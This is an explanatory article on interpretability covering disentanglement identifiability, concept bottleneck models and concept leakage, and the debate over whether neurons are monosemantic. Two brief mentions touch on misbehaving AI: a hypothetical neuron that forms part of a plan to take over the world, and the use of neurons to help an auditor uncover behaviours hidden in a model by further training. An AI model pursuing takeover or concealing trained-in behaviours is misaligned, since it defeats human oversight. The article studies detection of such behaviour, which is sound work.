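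*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) relaxes the linearity assumption. It assumes that small changes in different factors change the data in perpendicular directions, uses this to prove identifiability, and presents the proof as a challenge to the impossibility result. But the two results are compatible, because the impossibility theorem concerns arbitrary ways of generating data, and the new assumption rules most of them out. For example, two lamps that brighten the same pixels would violate this assumption.

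**An observed auxiliary variable.** *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) allows nonlinear mixtures if the factors depend on an extra observed variable but are independent of one another once its value is known. Suppose we know which day each disc was printed. On Mondays, size has variance 4 and brightness has variance 1, and on Tuesdays the variances are swapped. The covariance of u and v is half the difference between these variances, so it is 1.5 on Mondays and −1.5 on Tuesdays. With equal numbers of discs from both days, the covariance averages out to zero, and Code B looks as good as Code A. Requiring independence on each day separately excludes Code B.

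Recordings and videos come with a time index, and medical data often come with the name of a hospital, but an undated pile of photographs has no such variable. Even having one may not be enough to identify the factors. If the discs on Tuesdays came from a distribution with both variances doubled, the cloud of points would still be round every day, and knowing the day would not help identify the factors.

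Pairs of examples that differ in only a few factors can help us choose between codes. Suppose we have pictures of the same disc before and after a change that affects only its size or only its brightness. Each change alters one number in Code A and two in Code B, so we can choose the code in which fewer numbers change. Neighbouring frames of a video can provide such pairs. Edited copies of a photograph can too, but whoever makes the edits has to choose the factors in advance. Two unrelated photographs or proteins usually differ in too many ways for this to work.

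A related approach uses several instruments to record the same event, then identifies the factors the recordings share. Gamella and colleagues explain that this gives a weaker guarantee, because the method recovers the shared factors as a block, possibly mixed with one another. If a camera and a light sensor both depend on red, green and blue light, that shared dependence alone doesn't produce a separate number for each colour.

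**Interventions.** The methods so far mostly treat factors as independent, at least given the auxiliary variable. *Causal representation learning* lets factors affect one another and typically uses interventions, which are experiments that change factors directly. *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space* (de la Fuente, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) builds on two theorems. Ahuja and colleagues proved that one can recover the factors up to a linear map and a shift if each intervention targets a single factor and the function from factors to data is a suitable polynomial. Zhang and colleagues narrowed the remaining ambiguity to reordering, rescaling and shifting the factors, under further conditions on how the factors affect one another.

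Biology has some of the best data for this. In a Perturb-seq experiment, researchers disable chosen genes and measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) also mentions microscope images of cells taken after a gene knockout or drug treatment. In contrast, researchers can't intervene on a star or a patient's past.

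### Trying the methods on real systems

The light tunnel is deliberately simple, with five factors that the researchers set: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarisers. A network trained with labels reliably recovered these factors from the camera images, so the images contained the necessary information. Gamella and colleagues then tested three published methods that did not learn from such labels.

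The first method used interventions on each factor. Its score was the average correlation between its components and the factors after the best one-to-one matching, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.891 on images from a noise-free simulator but 0.285 on real ones, and five runs on the real images produced vastly different estimates of how the factors affected one another. The second method looked for factors shared between instruments. It recovered the light colours but not the polariser angles, even though one of its inputs came from a sensor that measured an angle almost directly. The third method used time sequences and a record of which factor the researchers changed at each step. Its components explained only 9% of the variance in their matching factors on real data, and 12% in simulation.

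Noise probably explains the first method's failure. It can't be the main explanation for the other two, which did about as badly on simulated data. These failures show that a proof of identifiability doesn't guarantee that the available program will find the factors, even in a system much simpler than a cell. They don't refute the theorems, which assume unlimited data and perfect training.

The assumptions also fail for cells. Disabling one gene probably affects several biological processes at once, according to de la Fuente and colleagues. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) adds that the experiments never disturb many of the hidden variables. It therefore aims only to separate the factors that respond to interventions from those that do not.

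Nobody knows the true factors of a cell, so a method's success there is hard to check. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) checks its method on computer-rendered images instead. A nonlinear probe explained 96% of the variance in the factors that respond to interventions and 99.8% in the rest. But such a probe can combine components, so it would also get a perfect score on Code B. The result shows that the code retains the factors, but it doesn't show that each factor has its own component.

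Scores that match components with factors one to one can mislead too. Joshi and colleagues found that the score from the first light-tunnel test could reach 0.97 for an entangled code when the factors were strongly correlated. In the disc example, the code (2s + b, s + 2b) mixes size and brightness in both components. It scores 0.89 if size and brightness are independent and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, because each factor is then nearly a copy of the other. A code that had lost nine of ten factors received a perfect disentanglement score on another common measure.

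### True factors that people do not understand

Even if a method recovered the true factors, people might not understand them, such as the biology that makes an apple ripe in Marconato and colleagues' example. In Ross and colleagues' multiple-choice test, people's accuracy on the true factors was close to 100% for a shape's type and size, but about 33%, the level of guessing, for its rotation and for the phase of a wave. People could also hardly see a change in a wave's frequency when the wave was nearly flat. But when people could move the sliders themselves, they did best with the true factors, so the still pictures caused part of the difficulty.

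There may also be no single true set. Joshi and colleagues describe a current I flowing through a resistor, with voltage V, resistance R and surrounding temperature T. One could measure all four, but two laws connect them:

R = R₀ ( 1 + α(T − T₀) ) and V = IR

where R₀, α and T₀ are constants. Only two of the four quantities can vary freely. A code that outputs T and I is complete, but so is one that outputs R and V, since R gives the temperature and V/R gives the current. An electrician might prefer one pair and a heating engineer the other. Joshi and colleagues say that the right level of description depends on the task and that the representation alone can't determine it.

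In cells, the conditions for identifying factors can even conflict with making them readable. de la Fuente and colleagues report that factors from earlier causal methods did not correspond directly to known biological processes. Making each factor a single process would conflict with the theorems, which require each intervention to target one factor, because disabling a gene usually disturbs several processes. The researchers therefore made each factor a weighted combination of processes. They built published lists of the genes in each process into the encoder, and gave genes outside a list only a small influence on that process's value. On new combinations of disabled genes, the model predicted gene activity about as well as the original, unreadable version. The published lists, rather than the cell data, let a biologist read off which processes make up a factor, though the combination itself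 may have no name.

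## Training a model to use named concepts

If data alone don't determine which factors people would name, developers can supply the names during training. A *concept bottleneck model* predicts a list of named concepts from the input and then computes its output from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older idea for modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tested it on knee X-rays and photographs of birds.

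Each training example has an input x, concept labels c and a target y. For the X-rays, y is a grade from 0 to 3 for the severity of arthritis, and c is a set of ten ratings by radiologists of features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. For the birds, y is one of 200 species, and c is a list of 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The encoder g computes one number per concept, and a smaller function f computes the output f(g(x)) from those numbers. *Joint* training minimises

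L = L_Y( f(g(x)), y ) + λ Σⱼ L_Cⱼ( gⱼ(x), cⱼ )

averaged over the examples. The first term penalises wrong outputs, the second penalises wrong concepts, and λ sets the balance between them. Koh and colleagues also trained the two stages separately. *Sequential* training fits g to the concept labels and then fits f to g's predictions. *Independent* training fits f to the true labels instead, although f will receive predictions once the model is in use.

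In a simplified version of the model with two concepts, the rule might be grade = 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs. If the encoder outputs 1 for narrowing and 2 for spurs on an X-ray, the predicted grade is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. If a radiologist then sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image, she can set spurs to 0, and the model recomputes the grade as 0.6. The actual model used all ten concepts and a small network instead of the rule, but correction worked the same way.

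### The original results

| Training | Typical error in X-ray grade | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. On birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points. The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, while linear probes on the ordinary network got 9% wrong. When Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto backgrounds that no longer matched their species, the joint model misclassified 48% of them and the ordinary network 63%.

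Correcting two concepts reduced the error on X-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, so the experiment shows how the model responds to correct information but not how well a radiologist would work with it.

The effect of correcting concepts also depended on how the model was trained. On X-rays, the independent model was slightly worse than the others without correction but the best once all ten concepts were correct, because f had trained on true values. In a joint model with λ too small, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the second stage had learned to use the predictions for something other than what the concept names described.

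### A score that carries something else

This is *concept leakage*, which concept alignment rules out. Suppose a model has to tell two equally common species apart, and one of its concepts is "red wings". Half the birds of each species have red wings, so wing colour is no help. The encoder gives the birds these scores:

| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Red wings | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| No red wings | 0.2 | 0.1 |

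Anyone who rounds the scores gets the wing colour right every time. But a small network can also read the species from them, since 0.9 and 0.2 always mean A, and 0.8 and 0.1 always mean B. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the class y that the score ĉ adds to the yes-or-no concept c. Here it is

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

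The component labelled "red wings" identifies the species perfectly, even though wing colour cannot. Someone who trusted the label would conclude that the species differ in wing colour. If they then corrected a score to exactly 1, they would erase the information about the species and give the second stage a value it had never received in training.

Concept accuracy cannot reveal this leakage, because it depends only on whether each score is on the correct side of 0.5. A ranking measure would also give a perfect result, since every red-winged bird scores above every other bird. Joint training does little to prevent the leakage. Compared with scores of 0.9 for all red-winged birds and 0.1 for all others, the leaky scores raise the average concept penalty by about 0.06 nats. At λ = 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, this adds only 0.0006 to the total loss, while the species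 penalty can fall from 0.69 almost to zero.

Scores can leak even if the encoder never trains on the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder to say whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using pictures that contained neither. The correct answers were therefore always "no", which can't help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network given only the two scores told odd from even 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A score depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it keeps some information about how the pictures differ.

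Leakage gets worse when the model lacks a concept that the class depends on. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the class depended on three independent yes-or-no concepts, but the model had labels and components for only two. A network given the true values of those two ranked a positive example above a negative one 87.5% of the time. The jointly trained bottleneck model did so 99.9% of the time, so it must have passed information about the third concept through the components named after the other two.

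Detecting leakage requires a separate test. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class. Starting with the least related concepts, they train one simple classifier on the true values and another on the model's scores, then repeat this as they add more concepts. Wherever the scores predict the class better than the true values do, the scores contain extra information about the class. On a leakage scale from 0 to 1, models trained on human labels scored 0.10 for birds, 0.18 for synthetic shapes and 0.41 for celebrity faces. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models that have similar accuracy on both the concepts and the task but leak different amounts.

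### Stopping the leak

The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the second stage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) calls rounded scores *hard* and unrounded ones *soft*, and attributes leakage to the soft ones. Rounding removes the leak in the red wings example but discards the encoder's uncertainty. It also isn't a complete solution, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts can together capture much of the structure of simple images. They also tried adding spare components for missing concepts and making the components uncorrelated, but information still leaked.

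Independent training keeps the second stage from learning to exploit the leak, but it led to more errors on birds in the original results. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes removing the extra information from the scores. During training, an additional network predicts each component's value from the true concept alone, and the loss penalizes the encoder when the prediction is wrong. In our example, this network would have to predict the same value for all red-winged birds, so the penalty would push 0.9 and 0.8 together. The component then becomes a minimal sufficient representation of its concept, and the model loses any information that the list of concepts omits.

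This loss can be severe. A model that has to recognise reptiles will struggle if "scales" isn't on the list. A list is *complete* if its concepts are sufficient for the target, so that I(Y; X | C) is close to zero. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that incomplete lists are normal in practice, so some leakage is necessary.

A model can also use information outside its named concepts through a side channel, a set of unnamed components that bypass them. Koh and colleagues warned that a side channel may also carry information about the named concepts, so changing a concept no longer has a clean effect. Barbiero and colleagues' small language model with a side channel had this problem. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, add a penalty for relying on the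 side channel, which lets a designer choose how much accuracy to give up for interpretability.

Espinosa Zarlenga instead trains the model to respond properly to corrections. The training loss gains a term for the errors that remain in the output after all the predicted concepts have been replaced with their true values:

L_int = E[ L_Y( f(g(x | C := c)), y ) ]

The easiest way to reduce this term is to use the named components for the listed concepts and the unnamed ones for the rest. Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on birds with only 22 of the 112 attributes and 500 unnamed components. The model classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without a side channel. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and correcting concepts improved the more accurate model further.

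The named concepts also kept much of their role. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five components with the largest weights in the two models, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two runs of the model without a side channel shared 4.5. Without the extra loss term, the two models shared only 2.0.

Even so, most of the 26-point gain comes through unnamed components. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its predictions either, and is much less accurate. That is a good argument for someone who wants to correct the model, but a weaker one for someone who has to simulate it, because 22 named numbers determine the leak-free model's output, right or wrong.

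### Who writes the list?

Knee X-rays suit this method because radiologists already use the ten features to decide the grade. Birdwatchers have words for the parts and colours that distinguish species, and everyone has words for describing faces. Cells are an intermediate case because biologists have named processes in them, but those may not be the right factors. There are far fewer established terms for describing wearable sensor data and proteins.

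Even when people have names for the concepts, labelling is expensive and error-prone. The bird labels were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) notes that all training pictures of a species then have the same concept labels. An encoder could therefore get every attribute right by recognising the species, without using the part of the picture that shows the wings, even though the bottleneck is meant to make the model predict the species from its attributes.

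In newer methods, a language model such as GPT-3 typically lists phrases that might help identify each class. A vision-language model such as CLIP then scores how well each phrase fits each picture, and these scores replace human labels. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that this works only for concepts that people can put into words and that an existing model can recognise, which rules out many specialised tasks.

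Such models can classify well even when the phrases are nonsense. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, built bottlenecks from random strings of letters and from words in an article on Roman law. Both exceeded 85% accuracy on photographs from 100 classes. The reason is that many recent designs take a picture's embedding z from an existing network, apply a linear map W_c to get the concepts and another linear map W_f to get the classes. Since

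W_f W_c z = W z, with W = W_f W_c,

the two stages are equivalent to one linear classifier on z. With enough concepts, the second stage can undo whatever mixing the first one did, just as a linear probe could read size from either disc code.

To fix this, Tapli and colleagues make the concept encoder nonlinear. Replacing sensible concepts with random strings then reduced accuracy by about 25 points, so the choice of concepts did matter. But accuracy with random strings was still roughly 60%, where guessing would give 1%, and they say their models need further tests for leakage. Even with sensible concepts, the nonlinear model was less accurate than an ordinary linear classifier. It reached 82.3%, or 85.5% when also trained to imitate the linear classifier, which reached 91.3%.

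They also propose checking, before training, whether each picture strongly matches a few phrases or weakly matches many. The check uses an entropy score whose worst possible value is about 4.61. For the 100-class photographs, sensible concepts scored 3.66 and Roman law 4.50. For birds, the difference was small: the attributes people had chosen scored 4.31 and Roman law 4.49.

### Do machine-made labels mean what they say?

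Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on synthetic pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square. The model had to identify which of 36 combinations of shape, colour and texture each picture showed. They measured accuracy with a second stage trained on the model's own concept scores, then replaced that stage with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. If each score measures the concept it is named after, the correct rule should also give accurate answers.

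| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Classes correct, learned second stage | Classes correct, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, but on different-looking pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

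All six models are nearly perfect by the usual measure. But with the correct rule, the model trained on labels from Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects from a description, does barely better than guessing. Its concept accuracy of 85% is misleading because most concepts are absent from any one picture, and Grounding DINO often missed those that were present.

The row with random errors shows that wrong labels are not always harmful, because random mistakes average out during training. Systematic mistakes teach the encoder a different concept. If a labeller reports a boat whenever there is water, the encoder learns to detect water under the name "boat". True labels can also fail if they come from another collection of pictures. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the more easily a classifier could tell the two collections apart, the worse the concepts carried over (a correlation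 above 0.9). The classifier's success can therefore serve as a warning sign, and measuring it requires no concept labels for the new pictures.

Coloured shapes on a white background are a hard case for models trained on photographs, so these failures may exaggerate the problem. Debole and colleagues compared machine labels with human ones in 2025 and found that the quality of the machine labels varied greatly with the subject. For birds, 97% of the attributes that Grounding DINO reported were present, and it reported 90% of the attributes that were present. For faces, both figures were close to 55%.

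Accurate labels for one subject are therefore weak evidence that a model will label another accurately, and good predictions are weak evidence that the labels are good. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) trained a label-free concept bottleneck model, a popular design, with CLIP's labels for the birds. It identified species almost as well as a model trained on human labels, scoring 0.67 against 0.69 on a measure that balances missed and false detections. But its concept scores ranked pictures with an attribute above pictures without it only 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

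A few expert labels can fix much of this. The 2026 study used labels on about 340 pictures and extended them to pictures with similar embeddings using a Gaussian process, a statistical method for interpolating between known examples. On the same kind of balanced measure, concept predictions for birds scored 0.82 or 0.89, depending on the embedding, against 0.86 for a model trained on all the human labels. For skin lesions, the method scored about as well as full labelling (0.67 against 0.65), while three designs that relied on machine labels all scored 0.42. It scored below full labelling on faces and synthetic shapes. The method needs far fewer human labels, but they still have to come from someone who knows the concepts. For the skin lesions, the concepts were seven diagnoses that only a specialist can assign.

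### A concept layer in a large model

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has applied the approach to language. Its Steerling-8B, the model with about 33,000 labelled concepts, has 8 billion parameters, and the company's *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a concept layer through which every prediction has to pass. According to the company's *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) and performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much. Users can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining. The company also trained models of many sizes, and its *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that both capability and interpretability improved with scale.

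A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no effect on its output. In Barbiero and colleagues' tests, the model's predictions did depend on its concepts, which counts against part of this objection. But the tests didn't establish that the concepts match their labels, and the image models' concepts failed to match theirs.

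The labels also did not cover everything the model learned. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes thousands of other concepts that the model learned without being trained to represent them, including British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters. Researchers had to find and name these after training, as they would in an ordinary network.

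## Whether single neurons are already readable

When a network learns more than its labels cover, people have to find the rest afterwards, and single neurons are the obvious place to look. Bau and colleagues' experiment with rotated units suggested that neurons match human concepts much more often than random directions do. But many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In a small language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

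For years the leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed the idea in networks small enough to understand fully. If the hypothesis is right, reading neurons one at a time is mostly futile, and researchers first have to separate the features with a second model such as a sparse autoencoder. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence. Cammarata had helped produce that evidence.

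### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to store three features: "cat", "car" and "boat". It can give each one a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activations are the sum of the directions of the features present. A later layer recovers a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adding the two products and replacing a negative total with zero.

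| Present in the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Recovered cat | Recovered car | Recovered boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature is recovered perfectly when it appears alone, but two together are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are rare. If each feature appears independently in 1% of pictures, two or more appear together in about 0.03% of pictures, but that rises to 50% if each feature appears in half the pictures.

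Neither neuron has a single meaning here. The second is positive for cars and negative for boats. We could also rotate the three directions together by any angle without changing the recovered values, but each neuron would then mix the features differently. The mixture in a neuron would therefore be arbitrary, and studying it would reveal almost nothing about how the network groups things.

A mixed neuron doesn't prove superposition, though. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* presents superposition as one possible explanation for observed polysemanticity and gives three others. Features may lie along perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. The rotated disc code is an example, since it mixes two features in two neurons without storing any extra features. The network may also encode features nonlinearly, or build its representations without separate features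 at all.

### The neuron for cats and cars

The standard example of arbitrary mixing was neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, Google's image network from 2014. Borowski and colleagues used the same network, also called GoogLeNet, in their tests with people. In 2020 Cammarata, Chris Olah and others described the neuron as responding to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Three years later, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quoted those words when it explained superposition to a general audience.

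Cammarata has since gone back to the same pictures to look for one thing they might all show. His answer was a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he reached this answer in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model. Pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains also activate the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

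The pool table is better evidence than another cat would be, because someone who thought the neuron detected "cats and cars" would not have expected it to respond to one. V shapes are a less obvious description of cat legs. In a revision of 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. It remains unclear how far the V alone is enough. Showing the neuron a V-shaped roof would help show whether it responds to any V or mainly to Vs on cats and cars.

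### One principle of learning or two

Cammarata's case also rests on a car detector in the 2020 paper, whose output seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. He and Olah had taken this for superposition, with the network storing "car" in the dog neurons so that a later layer could recover it, as in the table above. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

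His next premise is that the messy layers came from poor architecture and weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained the network with later design improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Superposition predicts that small networks would instead combine unrelated things in the same neuron.

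This comparison of sizes is the best evidence in the essay because the two explanations predict different results, but it depends on someone's judgement of what is easy to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues measured people's accuracy instead and found none of eight other networks easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, though they did not test Cammarata's retrained version.

Most of the apparent mixing in the remaining neurons is what Cammarata calls *recursive generalization*, in which related meanings branch off from a neuron's original one as it learns. One neuron in a language model began by detecting "iy", then also detected "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", where the letters "i" and "y" are not adjacent. Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic. More branches appear among weak activations. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly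 to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to people around him.

Cammarata concludes that networks learn only by grouping similar things, and don't also pack unrelated things together. If so, researchers can study neurons directly, and each neuron they understand narrows down what its neighbours could be doing. He speculates that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

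The conclusion is broader than the evidence from InceptionV1 supports. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* probed seven language models for more than 100 features and reported that early layers store many features in superposition, across small combinations of neurons, while middle layers have seemingly dedicated neurons for higher-level features. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, an old image network, were less complete and less interpretable than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata could attribute that result to AlexNet's age, but the superposition in the early layers of language models is harder to dismiss.

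### What the percentages count

For modern language models, Cammarata's figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. He estimates that about 90% of neuron *poles* have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Each neuron in such a model computes two weighted sums of its inputs, a "gate" and an "up" value, and then

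activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. With a gate of 5, an up value of 2 gives an activation of about 10, and an up value of −2 gives about −10. With a gate of −5, the activation is close to zero for both up values. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to the model's running representation of the text. A strong negative activation therefore moves that representation in the opposite direction from a strong positive one, and can have a different effect.

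Counting poles is reasonable, but if 90% of poles have one main job, as few as 80% of neurons may have one main job at each pole, because the other 10% of poles could all belong to different neurons. Even those 80% can have two jobs, one at each pole. In the three-feature example, the second neuron would pass at both poles, with "car" at one and "boat" at the other.

The comparison with the past is even less direct. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, interpretable by its most generous measure. He now reckons that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. Sampling error is only about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap, but the two figures come from different tests. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron and then used it to predict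 the neuron's activations word by word. A neuron counted only if the predictions matched the real activations well. The new figure counts neurons whose responses share a main meaning. "V shapes" could be the right meaning for a neuron and still predict poorly how strongly it will respond to a given picture.

The tools also improved between the two counts, so some of the rise is real progress in finding descriptions, but the ratio of 70 to 1.7 does not measure that progress. Cammarata warns that the percentages change with the threshold for weak activations and with what one counts as "one thing". He had removed the overall score from a draft but put it back because early reviewers felt lost without a number.

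### Readable parts and the whole

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind and took part in the Othello study, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". If "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one meaning because a chain of steps connects them, a high percentage of single-meaning neurons is partly a result of the definition. Cammarata would reply that the steps matter because people can follow a neuron with related branches but not an arbitrary mixture.

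Nanda also objects that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, even if every neuron has one narrow meaning. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Similarly, in the XOR example, each coin toss has a clear meaning, but neither alone shows whether the two match. A catalogue of neurons would also need to explain how later layers combine them, and there are many more combinations than neurons.

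*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because naming a model's parts is only a small fraction of understanding how it works.

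### Switching neurons off

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion that Goodfire published on 10 November. The model is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many alternative blocks of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks at every step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. So weak activations, where descriptions are vaguest, have little effect on the model's predictions, at least on average.

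Tigges and colleagues also changed what "one job" means. They grouped each neuron's activations into *modes* according to which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, rather than whether the texts that activate it resemble one another. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all their effect. This answers part of Nanda's first objection, since the grouping no longer depends only on a person's sense of what belongs together. They are also more cautious than the essay, and say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

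The sparsity result looks different across more models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in error in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per piece of text. The number also rose with size in all four families of models that don't use a mixture-of-experts design. Goodfire had also left one always-active block untouched. When inneratom-ai counted that block, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%, although ranking all the active neurons together lowered the share needed to 12%.

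Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of features as the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders, so sparse autoencoders may not be an easy solution. But nobody can hold 286,000 neurons in mind, however clear each one is. Barbiero and colleagues' third premise, that a person must be able to handle how the concepts combine, fails even with far fewer neurons.

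In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, tested neurons by what each neuron adds to the output. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both on a question about password-cracking software and on one about the Gospels. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, even though the inputs seem unrelated. An automatic description of when the neuron fires did not mention John. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

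The phrase "at once" makes this test easier to pass than a test of whether a neuron has one meaning overall, since a neuron could promote one thing at its positive pole and something unrelated at its negative pole. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could read them but would have to read many.

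Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) selects neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, then uses them to detect harmful text. These detectors generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model by adding a neuron's output worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model through further training. The neurons' meanings were therefore good enough for these uses.

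### The describer's vocabulary

The John neuron looks mixed if you describe its inputs but simple if you describe its outputs. Cammarata gives a similar case, a neuron that fired on "pr" but also on seemingly random strings in web addresses. The strings turned out to contain words with "pr" once they were decoded. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical example of someone who has never heard of entropy and finds a neuron that detects it. The neuron's activation rises when a system gets warmer, but sometimes also when two gases mix, so the person concludes that it "must be polysemantic".

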